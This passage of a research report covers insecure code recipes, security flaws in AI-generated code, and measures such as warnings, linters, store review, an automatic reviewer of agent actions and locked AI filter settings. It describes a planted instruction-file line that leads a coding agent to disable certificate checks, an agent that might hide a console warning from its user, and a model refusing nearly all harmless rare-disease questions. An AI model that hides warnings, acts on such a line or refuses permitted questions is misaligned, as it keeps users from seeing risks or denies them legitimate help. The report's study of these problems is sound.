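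*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Meta's older Llama 3.3 on Java security tasks, including three about TLS: opening a connection, verifying the hostname and validating the certificate. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,019 valid programs in 1,080 attempts, and 373 of them (36.6 percent) misused a security library. It made no detectable mistakes with digital signatures, but connections remained one of its weak points. Llama 3.3 made a mistake in every valid program it wrote for the three TLS tasks.

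That is a bad result, though none of the Python developers in Acar and colleagues' test wrote a secure certificate check either. GPT-5.5's 36.6 percent is lower than the 45 percent of Stack Overflow answers that were insecure in the study of repeated Java snippets. But the tasks and the methods for finding mistakes differed, so the gap can't show that the model is safer.

The Java study also measures something slightly different from the spread of recipes, because its models were writing new programs, whereas a developer who looks for a recipe is already trying to fix an error. A model might write a correct connection from scratch and still suggest accepting every certificate when someone complains that a test server doesn't work. The study's "misuse" rates include other mistakes as well, so they don't show how many programs had no validation.

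*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a test for one way that code can skip certificate validation unnoticed. In the test, a model with extra training in secure code has to write a Python function that returns the TLS settings for connecting to a bank. The secure answer uses `ssl.create_default_context()`, which validates certificates, while the insecure one builds a bare settings object, which by default doesn't. Both connect to the bank without an error, and the insecure version contains no word like "disable" or "trust all" that might alert a reader.

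Rare mistakes of this kind matter more for an assistant than for a forum answer. If a model left out validation once in every 10,000 requests, a test with 1,080 programs would most likely miss the mistake. Over a million such requests, though, the model would write about a hundred insecure connections, each in a different project.

Broader studies report very different rates of vulnerable code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts and used a mathematical solver to prove that attackers could exploit flaws in the code. On average, 55.8 percent of the code was vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower rate for files in public GitHub projects. Schreiber and Tippe analyzed 7,703 such files credited to AI tools and found a detectable weakness in 12.1 percent.

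Much of that difference comes from which code the researchers examined and how they examined it. Most files in a real project do nothing risky, and scanners miss many problems. In *Broken by Default*, six industry scanners together flagged only 7.6 percent of the code. The true rate for real projects is therefore probably above 12.1 percent, but there is no good reason to expect it to be near 55.8 percent.

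None of Rashidi's 31 tasks involved an AI service's safety settings, and the Java study covered Java's own security libraries. These results don't carry over directly to content filters, where a good answer depends on who uses the app, and an assistant may have to ask about that.

### Can an assistant explain the risk or learn from mistakes?

Unlike a pasted snippet, a coding assistant can explain what a line does and answer questions about it. Models can often find flaws in their own code when asked to review it. In *Broken by Default*, they found 70 of 89 proven flaws this way. But asking five models for secure code from the start lowered their average rate of vulnerable code by only four percentage points, to 60.8 percent.

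Sometimes the explanation is already in the code. The wildcard example that Rashidi prints includes a comment about restricting access in production. Another model answer fetches any web address that a user submits, with a comment that a real app should check the address first. Most of the near-identical forum snippets that trust every certificate came without such a warning. But the developer still has to add the protection, and the program already runs without it.

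Asking the models to fix insecure code doesn't always work either. In Rashidi's tests, they succeeded 77 percent of the time. A common failure was to remove the insecure line without adding the right protection.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 percent of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its output, and only 7 percent said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. This caution may not help security much, because many developers will consider code verified once it runs.

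The other advantage is that a provider can correct a model for everybody at once. For *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs, with one version misusing an encryption library and the other using it correctly. They compared a model's internal activity on the two versions and extracted a single direction that pointed from insecure to secure code. Adding that direction to the model's activity as it wrote code raised the share of secure programs across four programming languages by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the provider or whoever runs an open model can do it.

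Even 5 points is a lot compared with the forum's record, where almost none of the insecure Java snippets that Jallow and Bugiel traced had ever been corrected. But progress isn't automatic, because a provider has to notice a problem and decide to fix it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites Wessling, who found that 45 percent of the code samples from AI models failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3.3 suggests that newer models do better, but the two come from different companies, so age may not be the reason.

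Errors in a coding assistant, like corrections to it, can reach many developers at once. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared Python code written by people and by AI models. ChatGPT's code had the same 45 types of weakness as the human code, but it repeated some of them far more often. One type, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer, appeared 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in the human code.

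### What do readers lose without votes, comments and dates?

Losing the votes probably does little harm, because they didn't distinguish secure answers from insecure ones. Losing the comments matters more. Jallow and Bugiel note that comments point out vulnerabilities and prompt people to edit their answers, and they found that a growing share of comments dealt with security. The process is slow, though. One snippet in their study was posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses, two of which were not fixed until July 2020. An assistant's reply appears in a private conversation, where other experts can't see it to correct it.

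A recipe's date matters most when the recipe is for AI settings. A reader who finds a Gemini recipe from July 2024 can at least see that it is old. A model trained on the same page may output the old default as fact, with no sign of its age. This would usually be harmless for Gemini, whose filters are now off by default, but an old Azure recipe can still weaken protection.

Links to sources would restore some of the missing context, because a developer could follow them to see the date and comments on the original post. In the 2026 survey, 93 percent of respondents called it at least somewhat important that an AI tool name its sources. But 16 percent visit Stack Overflow more often to check AI answers, which suggests that far fewer people check sources than want them named.

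### Instruction files as a new kind of recipe

Coding agents usually read an instruction file at the start of each session. Developers use it to tell the agent how to run the tests, which libraries to use and what to leave alone. People share these files as templates, which probably explains the identical instructions in the two social science papers.

Unlike a copied snippet, a copied instruction file can lead an agent to keep writing new downgrades. Suppose the clinic's file contains the sentence "The test server has a self-signed certificate, so turn off certificate checks." A scanner that looks for empty trust managers would miss this sentence because it isn't code. But an agent that follows it will turn off the checks each time it adds a connection, using different code in different files, so clone detection might not recognize the results as copies.

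The experiments on prompts suggest how well such files might work, though they tested single requests rather than shared files. A general request for security helped only a little in *Broken by Default*. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, pointing to the exact line fixed 26 cases in which asking for a secure solution had failed. A template that tells an agent to "follow security best practices" may therefore achieve less than its author hopes. A rule that names the mistake, such as "never turn off certificate validation; add the test server's certificate to the debug settings", is more likely to work. For the same reason, a bad instruction that names a particular setting may be very effective.

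If Ines finds the bad sentence, she can delete it, and the agent won't read it in later sessions. But the connections the agent has already written will stay as they are until someone looks for them.

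## Do warnings and nudges stop developers from pasting insecure code?

Warnings can stop some developers from using insecure code, but the direct evidence comes from small experiments, and timing seems to matter. In one experiment, warnings on a web page didn't reduce the number of insecure snippets people copied, but a second warning at the moment of copying apparently kept many of those snippets out of their programs.

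Both warnings are nudges, which change how people see their options and steer them toward one without removing any. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used nudges to make Stack Overflow safer to copy from, since developers are unlikely to stop copying. Their paper, *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, came two years after some of them had searched Android apps for insecure snippets.

### Adding warnings to Stack Overflow

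The researchers built a modified version of the site with four changes:

- A warning surrounded each insecure snippet, and a note under the faulty line explained the risk.
- Below the warning, a list of links led to similar snippets without known problems, which the site displayed in a green box with a check mark.
- If a reader copied an insecure snippet anyway, the warning came up again and the rest of the page blurred.
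- Search results put posts that contained only secure code first.

The researchers used a neural network to choose which snippets to mark. They trained it on 10,558 snippets whose code two security experts had labeled in about ten working days. Unlike the team's earlier classifier, the network processed each security command together with the commands connected to it, so it could distinguish keys produced by a random number generator from keys written into the code. Given one insecure and one secure piece of code, it rated the insecure one as riskier 99.2 percent of the time on average.

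A warning is more useful if it comes with an alternative, so the researchers checked how often Stack Overflow had one. They sorted code into eight jobs, such as making a key or checking a server's certificate, and compared the jobs that two methods do:

d(I, S) = 1 − |I ∩ S| / |I ∪ S|

*I* is the set of jobs that one method does insecurely, and *S* is the set that another does securely. If the insecure method makes a bad key and a bad initialization vector (a value that should make identical messages look different once encrypted), a secure method that makes only a key has a distance of 0.5, and one that makes both has a distance of 0. Of 6,442 insecure methods, 6,402 (99.37 percent, according to the paper) had at least one secure match at distance 0.

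A developer might not be able to simply swap in the matching secure code, because the eight jobs are very broad. An empty trust manager like the one Ines pasted would match any snippet with a sound trust manager, including one set up for somebody else's server, and she would still have to work out how to add her own test certificate. When the researchers also required the code to be similar, the share with a match fell to 94 percent at a loose threshold and about 75 percent at a stricter one.

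### What the nudges changed

Fischer and colleagues then gave 27 people, mostly students, five short Java tasks and an hour to finish them. Sixteen used the modified site and 11 used an ordinary version. Nobody told them that the study was about security or explained the warnings. The researchers' list of active nudges includes the warnings, recommendations and reminders, but not the re-ranked search.

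| Task | Secure solutions with nudges | Secure solutions without |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a cipher | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Generate a key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Write a trust manager that accepts only one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Create an initialization vector | 46.2% | Lower, but not significantly |
| Choose a TLS version | 38.5% | Lower, but not significantly |

The nudges had no significant effect on whether the code worked. This matters because developers would probably abandon a site that made it harder to finish their work.

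The warnings on the page did not reduce copying of insecure code. Participants copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones, whether or not they saw nudges. Those without nudges then generally pasted the insecure code into their programs, while those with nudges often dropped it and looked for something else. The group with nudges pasted no insecure snippets in the cipher, key and trust manager tasks.

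The researchers think the reminder made the difference, because it appeared between copying and pasting. That is plausible, but no group got the reminder without the other nudges. Some people may have copied a snippet first, then read the original warning and changed their minds.

The recommendations had surprisingly little effect. Participants clicked on them only 22 times, about a tenth of their visits to secure posts, and those clicks led to eight copies and four pastes. Most participants remembered the list but rated it 3.2 out of 5, while the other nudges scored above 4. They seem to have preferred going back and searching for themselves.

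### Where the nudges failed

On the initialization vector task, four insecure solutions came from snippets that the site had mistakenly recommended. A false check mark can do more harm than no mark, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking. Fischer and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write malicious code designed to fool the classifier, and the site would then recommend it.

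The remaining insecure solutions to that task came from people who had copied only secure code. They took the command that creates the initialization vector from one recommended snippet and filled the vector with an empty array from another, unrelated one. Each snippet was secure on its own, but the resulting vector wasn't random, and a site that checks snippets one at a time can't catch that.

On the TLS version task, by contrast, the site had correctly marked the insecure code. All the insecure solutions in the nudged group came from snippets with a clear warning, which people pasted despite the reminder.

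### How much can 27 people show?

The percentages describe very few people. For key generation, 84.6 percent fits 11 of 13 solutions and 40 percent fits 4 of 10. For trust managers, the figures fit 10 of 13 and 3 of 9. The paper reports p < 0.001 for both differences, which is hard to reconcile with numbers this small. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.04 for key generation and 0.08 for trust managers.

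The result across all five tasks is more convincing. The nudges multiplied the odds of a secure solution by 2.5 to 3.7, depending on what else the statistical model included. But each person submitted up to five solutions, and the published model has no term for the individual, so one careful student could count five times. The experiment is decent evidence that the nudges helped, but its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable.

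It also leaves out the situation in which people most often look for a recipe. The trust manager task told participants to reject every server but one, so code that accepted everything would have failed the assignment. Ines's app, by contrast, rejects a server that she wants it to accept, and the insecure snippet fixes that at once. A warning has to be more persuasive when the insecure code is the quickest way to finish. Participants also couldn't leave for another site, as an annoyed developer could.

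### Changing the search results without telling anyone

In a larger experiment, described in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) tested a nudge that developers wouldn't notice. They had first asked 192 developers to search Google for help with encryption, and found at least a 22.8 percent chance that one of the top three results led to insecure code on Stack Overflow. They then built a version of Google Search that moved secure pages up and insecure ones down.

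For the main test, 218 developers wrote code for three encryption tasks, some with the modified search and some with ordinary Google. With the modified search, 17 percent of the labeled results they saw were insecure, compared with 69 percent with ordinary Google. About two-thirds of clicks from the modified search went to secure pages, while 84 percent of clicks from ordinary Google went to insecure ones.

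The effect on the code was much smaller. Averaged over all developers, the modified search had no significant effect on security. It helped only those who searched a lot. Developers who searched more than the median wrote an average of 1.9 secure solutions out of three with the modified search, compared with about 1.6 with ordinary Google. Each extra search per task was associated with about 13 percent higher odds of a secure solution.

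Participants chose how much to search, so this comparison isn't fully random, and diligent developers may both search more and write better code. But searching more didn't help the group with ordinary Google, so diligence alone can't easily explain the pattern. Fischer and colleagues tuned the ranking on the same three tasks, whereas a general search engine's ranking would have to work for thousands of new problems.

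If a modified search gives developers the secure answer without their noticing, they can't get tired of the nudge and don't have to judge whether a warning is right. But they also don't learn to recognize the insecure answer when a colleague or a coding assistant suggests it.

### Warnings from the library itself

A warning on a website can't reach someone who gets the same code elsewhere. Gorski and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the warning into PyCrypto. When a program used a weak method, a message appeared in the console, where developers see their program's output. The message listed the file and line, described the danger, and included secure code to use instead and instructions for turning the warning off.

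The researchers sent 38,533 emails and posted in developer forums, but got only 53 usable participants, who averaged almost 16 years of software development experience. None knew that the library might have been modified. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions used a method that would have triggered a warning, and developers made only one of them secure before submitting it. The modified library showed warnings for 11 solutions, and developers made eight of them secure. The odds of fixing the code were 56 times as high with the modified library, although with so few cases the true figure could be far lower.

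The 73 percent success rate may also be too high. Five people who saw a warning left the study before finishing. If none of them would have fixed their code, the rate would be closer to half, which would still be a big improvement on one in 22.

Most people who followed the advice didn't copy it exactly. Several used the recommended cipher but chose a different mode, and two seemed to have trouble making the example work in their program. One person tried to switch the warning off and two ignored it. This is some evidence that a warning can lead developers to silence it, but in this experiment they were much more likely to fix their code.

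In the group whose library was modified to give warnings, only half of the insecure solutions triggered one, partly because the library didn't check for problems such as a non-random initialization vector. A developer who gets no warning may conclude that the code is safe.

The study also covered just one encounter with the warning, while a working developer might see it every day for months and tire of it. Gorski and colleagues had planned a longer trial to measure this fatigue. *Listen to Developers* (2020) also criticizes earlier warnings for programmers because designers had based them on research with ordinary computer users and on experts' opinions, without asking programmers what they needed.

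### What happens on live sites

Developers say they would like warnings about insecure code. For *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019), Verdi, Sami and colleagues reported vulnerable snippets to 174 GitHub projects and got 15 replies. Fourteen of the 15 developers agreed that automatic detection would help them, and seven wanted it in their browser. But only two had fixed the vulnerability, while eight decided to keep the code, arguing that nobody could reach it from the internet.

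Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that looks up each Stack Overflow answer in a database of known vulnerable snippets, explains the problem and suggests safer code. It would flag an accepted answer, viewed more than 174,000 times, that shows how to generate random text. The extension is a proof of concept, and the researchers didn't test whether it changes what people copy. It recognizes only snippets that somebody has already reviewed.

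There appears to be no published trial of security warnings on the live Stack Overflow site. Even an effective warning would mostly protect people who hadn't copied the code yet. According to CISPA's *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security* (2024), corrections to a snippet on the site often never reach software that already contains the snippet.

Since November 2017, GitHub has warned developers whose projects use libraries with known vulnerabilities. Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub*, studied the history of 41,097 projects and estimated that developers made about 149 percent more security updates than they would have without the warnings. In 2019 GitHub added a tool that prepares the update for the developer to approve, and the number of updates rose by another 32 percent. Developers kept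 most of these updates, so the changes probably didn't break much.

GitHub's alerts provide the best evidence that warnings work outside an experiment, but they flagged vulnerable libraries rather than pasted code. Replacing a library usually means changing a version number, while Ines would have to rewrite part of her app. GitHub also gave everyone the alerts at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes around that time may explain some of the increase. GitHub later began scanning developers' own code, where fixes take more work, and those scans had far less effect.

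### Alarming names and console warnings in AI tools

Some AI tools already warn developers about weakened settings. For example, Diffusers prints a console warning about public services when someone loads a model without its safety checker.

The makers of coding agents put the warning in the setting's name, as with Claude Code's "dangerously" option and Codex's "danger-full-access". Unlike a website warning such as Hugging Face's banner, the name is copied along with the code. A reviewer can also search for the word.

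Unlike the PyCrypto warning, though, a name doesn't explain what might go wrong or offer a safer way to get the same result. Someone who wants fewer interruptions from Claude Code would learn more from a message suggesting auto mode.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether these names or messages change what developers do. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so the word "dangerously" hasn't made the option rare. It may still put some people off, but nobody can tell how many without a comparison group that saw a neutral name.

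Fatigue is another concern, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The dialog for bypass mode appears only once, so users can't tire of it, but they may have forgotten it by the time they use the mode on something important.

No one seems to have counted the developers who look for ways to silence warnings in AI tools, but some do this with TLS warnings. The Python library urllib3 prints a warning whenever a program makes an HTTPS request without validating the certificate, and developers have asked on Stack Overflow how to suppress it. A common answer hides the message and leaves the connection just as insecure. Diffusers shows a warning when a developer disables a model's safety checker, unless the developer also marks the model as not needing one. Someone who copies both settings from a tutorial may never learn that the warning exists.

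A provider could test its warnings fairly easily. It could randomly show some users the current option name and others a message that explains the risk and offers a safer mode, then compare how many in each group still bypass the prompts a month later. It would also need to check whether those users were working in an isolated environment, because a warning that leads people to work in a container has succeeded even if they keep the option on.

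Coding agents complicate the use of warnings because they read the console too. If Ines's agent sees a warning that her app isn't validating certificates, it might fix the connection, or it might hide the warning to keep the output clean, in which case Ines would never see it.

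## Do linters, store reviews and locked settings work better?

A linter helped developers write more secure Android code in one small experiment, but Google's review of new apps let through 16 of 18 deliberately insecure test submissions. Developers can ignore a linter, but they can't change a locked setting or publish an app that fails a store's review. Locks can prevent downgrades that a linter only reports, but they also stop people who have a good reason to weaken a setting.

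### How does a linter find a bad pattern?

The simplest linter rules look for one particular piece of code. Android Lint, which comes with Google's developer tools, recognizes a hostname check that always returns "true" and so accepts a certificate for any domain. But Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues show in *A Stitch in Time* that Android Lint misses the same mistake in slightly more complicated code.

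More thorough tools follow values through a program. *CRYPTOGUARD* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a scanner for Java code that can find encryption keys written into a program. It starts at the line that uses the key and works backward through the variables and methods that supplied it. If the key comes from fixed text, such as "defaultkey", the scanner reports it.

Scanners can also flag harmless text. In one of the paper's examples, the program looks up its key in a settings file under the name "pass.key". A cruder scanner would report that name as a key, but CryptoGuard discards it because it is only a label. For eight of CryptoGuard's rules, refinements like this removed 76 percent of the alerts in a set of large open-source projects.

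CryptoGuard finds bad trust managers by checking whether the method that validates a server's certificate can ever raise an error. This catches code that a search for empty methods would miss. The Android app Sina Finance, for example, ran a proper certificate check but then ignored the error when a certificate failed.

### Does a linter help developers write secure code?

Nguyen and colleagues built FixDroid, a plug-in for Android Studio, Google's official program for writing Android apps. The plug-in looks for 13 mistakes as the developer types, explains the danger, and offers a one-click fix for some.

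The first three people to test FixDroid didn't notice that it had highlighted their code. The researchers added a warning icon, and all nine people in a second trial noticed it, though only three noticed the highlighting. All nine read the warnings, but eight still wrote insecure encryption code. The researchers then added a one-click fix for encryption.

In the main study, 39 professional developers and students had to connect to a server, encrypt some text and look up a name in a database. Everyone had Android Lint, but only one group got FixDroid's warnings and fixes. That group was more than twice as likely to write secure code for the connection and encryption tasks. FixDroid made little difference on the database task, although it had a fix for the security mistake there too. FixDroid had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

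FixDroid probably helped developers write secure code, but the study is too small to show how much. Across the three tasks, FixDroid multiplied the odds of a secure solution by an estimated 19.55, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.42 to 157.84. For a developer who would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of writing secure code, the central estimate implies an 89 percent chance, and the ends of the interval imply 51 and 99 percent.

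The participants may also have been unusually interested in security. The researchers emailed 210,854 Android developers, and only 16 finished the study. Few people replied until the emails mentioned that FixDroid helps developers write more secure code.

A one-click fix can leave code insecure if the advice behind it is flawed. FixDroid replaced the weak ECB encryption mode with CBC, and Firouzi and Ghafari later counted CBC as a flaw in their study of ChatGPT. CBC can be safe if the program also checks that nobody has altered the message, but FixDroid's fix only changed the mode.

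### What happens when a scanner reports a problem?

Rahaman and colleagues ran CryptoGuard on 46 projects from the Apache Software Foundation, whose open-source software many companies use. They checked all 1,295 alerts by hand and found that 1,277 (98.6 percent) were correct. Thirty-nine projects had at least one mistake. Six projects had trust managers that accept any certificate, and one of those projects, the business software OFBiz, used its trust manager by default when connecting to the shipping company UPS.

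An alert can correctly identify a bad pattern in code that is still harmless. The developers of Hadoop, a system for storing large amounts of data, said they used the outdated function MD5 only to detect accidental damage to files. The developers of another project, Spark, confirmed that their random numbers were predictable but said that nothing important depended on them. They did promise to remove the code that accepted any hostname or certificate.

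Many developers reject scanner reports. In *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, Zhang, Kabir and colleagues ran six scanners on 200 Apache projects and sent developers 57 reports. Of the 47 developer responses, 30 were rejections. In the other 17, developers wanted to deal with the problem, and nine of them used the scanner's suggested fix. Developers complained that the suggestions were vague, wanted proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, or said that the code was only for testing.

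A linter in an app developer's editor also can't do much about code that arrives in a library. Rahaman and colleagues scanned 6,181 Android apps and found that 96 percent of the faulty trust managers were in libraries. Pourali and colleagues, who tested live connections, traced faults in Google Play apps more often to the apps' own code than to libraries. Both results can be right, because apps include a lot of library code they never run. A linter might prevent more faulty code if library makers used it, since each of their mistakes can end up in thousands of apps.

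### How can developers satisfy a linter without fixing anything?

An app that pins a single key can no longer connect if the server changes that key. Google therefore recommends adding a backup pin. Android Lint suggests one if it finds only a single pin, but it doesn't check whether the backup works.

Oltrogge and colleagues found 566 apps with a backup pin in their network settings. In 47 cases the pins didn't work, for instance because they were empty. Some developers had added a backup pin that began with a row of As or Bs, or had copied the real pin and changed one character. Either clears the warning. The app is no easier to attack, because the real pin still applies, but the backup will be useless when the server's key changes.

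A fake pin made of Bs also appears in examples online, so some of these developers may have pasted it without realizing they had to replace it, rather than to silence Lint.

Lint also had no rule for some mistakes that would have been easy to detect. In 1,310 apps, developers had entered a full web address where the file needs only a domain name, so Android ignored the settings for those domains without showing an error. Possemato and Fratantonio found nine apps that pinned certificates and also contained a setting that overrode the pins, and nothing had warned their developers.

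### Are there linter rules for AI settings?

The closest equivalents for AI filters are rules that a company can apply to its own cloud account. Microsoft lists four for Azure, all still in preview, that check whether a deployed model has the required content filtering. They can report a filter that is too weak but can't block it, even though Microsoft describes them as a way to "mandate" filtering. Several other rules on the same list can block a change, including one that restricts which models staff may deploy.

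Turbot (2026), a company that sells tools for managing cloud accounts, advertises rules that go further by locking the filtering mode so that nobody can quietly switch it off. Its rule requiring an approved filter policy can either check a deployment or enforce the policy. The rule does nothing until the customer attaches it to particular resources, so a company could install it and wrongly believe its filters were protected.

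Neither company appears to have published figures on how accurate these rules are or how many customers use them. Kapner and colleagues' scanner for agent permissions is better documented, and its early false alarms about the "find" command show how hard such rules are to get right.

Rules for Azure also have to cover agents. According to Microsoft, a filter assigned to an agent completely replaces the filter on the agent's model. The four Azure rules check model deployments, so a deployment could presumably pass even if the agent using it has a weaker filter.

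The same Microsoft page has two filter labels the wrong way round. It describes "Low" as flagging everything of low severity or worse, but labels it "Least restrictive". "High" flags only the most severe content, but is labelled "Most restrictive". A developer who trusted the labels and wanted the strictest filter would choose the loosest one, and anyone who based a linter rule on them would make the same mistake.

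A rule that searches for BLOCK_NONE would be easy to write but not very useful, since the filters on current Gemini models are off by default. It would flag many lines that don't weaken anything and miss every app that has no safety settings. A better rule might require a written reason beside any threshold looser than the company's standard. But if nobody reads the reasons, developers can write anything, just as they did with the backup pins.

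### Can automatic review replace permission prompts?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who were tired of approving the coding agent's risky actions used to have two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs new configuration for each new capability, or turn off the approval prompts, which is "unsafe in most situations".

Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, is a middle option. The user can switch it off, but while it is on, it can block an action without asking the user. If the agent keeps trying a blocked action, the user eventually gets a prompt.

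In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Other tests suggest that it also rarely blocks harmless requests. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real requests at Anthropic. At that rate, an agent making 200 harmless requests a day would have fewer than one blocked on average. Users therefore have much less reason to turn off auto mode than to turn off the prompts.

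Auto mode also misses some harmful actions. It let through 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 overeager agent actions. The second figure represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends an isolated environment and warns that the review slightly increases cost and delay.

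Anthropic also found that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may have saved them time, but customers chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have been using agents more.

Another option is to ask people less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, according to hyrax.dev, a software company's site. The company attributes the difference to developers reading plans but clicking through prompts by reflex. That may be partly true, but people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

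### What did Google Play's review catch?

Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store would block new apps and updates with three kinds of faulty certificate check. These were trust managers that accept bad certificates, hostname checks that accept the wrong name, and web views that ignore certificate errors. (A web view displays web pages inside an app.)

Oltrogge and colleagues tested this by submitting apps with these faults, as a careless developer might. They removed every accepted app immediately, and nobody had installed one.

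| Fault | Submissions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trust manager | 8 | 0 |
| Hostname check | 4 | 0 |
| Web view | 3 | 1 |
| Library with a known fault | 3 | 1 |

Google Play accepted empty trust managers, even one the researchers had named "TrustAllTrustManager". It blocked a web view that ignored every certificate error, but accepted the same code when the researchers put it behind a debugging switch.

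The blocked library was an old version of ACRA, which reports crashes. The test app never ran ACRA's faulty code, while some accepted apps ran an empty trust manager. The review therefore seems to have recognized certain known pieces of code instead of testing how an app handles a bad certificate.

The researchers also ran CryptoGuard on 15,000 randomly chosen apps from the store. It found faulty trust managers in 5,202 and faulty hostname checks in 2,232. Some apps had both, and 5,511 apps, or 36.7 percent, had at least one of the two faults. Google's review had not removed such code from the store.

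But CryptoGuard can't detect whether an app ever runs the faulty code, and many of these apps probably don't. When researchers later tested live connections, only about 3 to 6 percent of Google Play apps accepted a bad certificate. Google may also have improved its review since Oltrogge and colleagues published their results in 2021.

Even an effective app store review would miss most AI settings, because the store can't see filters that a company sets in its cloud account or on its own server. No app store appears to have announced a check for such settings.

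### Can a downgrade work only during testing?

Android ignores debug overrides in released apps. Oltrogge and colleagues found 10,085 released apps that still contained them. In 9,904 of these apps, the overrides trusted certificates added by the phone's user, a setting that would have weakened the apps' security if it had been in the main part of the configuration file.

Many developers didn't use this safer option, and thousands of apps trusted user-added certificates in their main settings. The main settings of 41 apps trusted certificates that developers use to inspect their own app's traffic. Those certificates almost certainly belonged in the debug section. Developers can also still write an empty trust manager, which works even in released apps. A test-only setting prevents mistakes only if developers use it and the old shortcut no longer works.

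An AI provider could offer something similar, such as a test key that loosens the filters but stops working when the app is released. This would help developers who turn a filter off while debugging and then forget to turn it back on. It wouldn't help Ines with her AI feature, because the filter blocked a real patient's message in the released app. Her certificate problem, by contrast, existed only on the test server.

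### What does it cost to require approval?

Microsoft lets every Azure customer change the severity at which a filter blocks content, but customers need approval to turn a filter partly or completely off. Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible program, can apply.

This rule wouldn't have stopped Ines from following the tutorial. The recipe she pasted blocks only high-severity content, a setting any customer can choose. The approval scheme limits how far a developer can loosen a filter but allows a careless change within that limit.

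It also shuts out some people with a real need. A small company that moderates abusive comments may have to turn a filter off to do its work, but it can't apply without an account team. An older version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* was stricter, limiting applications to "managed customers" and stating that it was not currently possible to become one.

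In January 2025, one customer complained of "constant problems" with filters that were too strict and asked Microsoft for help after it rejected an application to remove them (nonplasmic, 2025, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*). The post doesn't explain what the customer's product did, so Microsoft may have had good reason to refuse. There appear to be no public figures on how many customers apply, how many succeed, or whether the scheme prevents harm.

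Customers who can't get approval may also move to a service with less protection. They could use a recent Gemini model, whose adjustable filters are already off, or run an open model themselves. The approval scheme protects a customer's users only if the customer stays on Azure.

Google Cloud lets only some customers use BLOCK_NONE, which turns the filters off but still returns safety ratings that developers can use for their own moderation. Any customer can leave the filters off on a recent model without getting the ratings. The restriction therefore makes it harder for developers to run their own moderation, without preventing anyone from going unfiltered.

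### When does it make sense to lock a setting completely?

Users would lose little if certificate validation were completely locked, but such a lock is hard to add later. Google told Pourali and colleagues that it couldn't fix a related weakness in Android without the risk of breaking existing apps.

Locked AI protections can have much bigger downsides. Fable 5 refused almost all of the rare disease questions, and developers had no setting that would fix this. A lock may still be justified when the harm could be a biological weapon.

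A provider can make locked settings less of a burden by exempting people it has verified, as Anthropic does for life scientists. But someone has to check each applicant, and small organizations may find it harder to qualify, as they do on Azure.

The table starts with the measures that leave developers the most choice.

| Measure | Evidence | Size of effect | How it failed | Tested on AI settings? |
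|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linter in the editor | Experiment with 39 people using FixDroid | About 20 times the odds of secure code, with a range of 2 to 158 | Little effect on the database task; people overlooked plain highlighting | No |
| Scanner that reports problems | CryptoGuard on 46 projects; 47 developer responses to reports from six scanners | 98.6% of CryptoGuard's alerts correct; nine developers used a suggested fix | Developers rejected most reports | Partly; a scanner for agent permissions, but no published results for filter rules |
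| Automatic review of agent actions | Anthropic's own tests | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands; people refused 13.6% | Missed 17% of 52 overeager actions | Yes |
| Store review | 18 test submissions to Google Play | Blocked two | Accepted empty trust managers | No |
| Downgrade that works only in testing | Settings in released Android apps | Harmless leftover overrides in 10,085 apps | Thousands of apps had the same kind of downgrade in their main settings | No |
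| Provider approval | Microsoft's rules and one customer's complaint | Unknown | Allows careless changes below the limit; excludes many small customers | In use on Azure, with no published results |
| Complete lock | Tests of Fable 5's refusals | Refused 99.4% of one harmless set; benefit not measured | Developers couldn't correct the over-blocking | Yes, but only for over-blocking |
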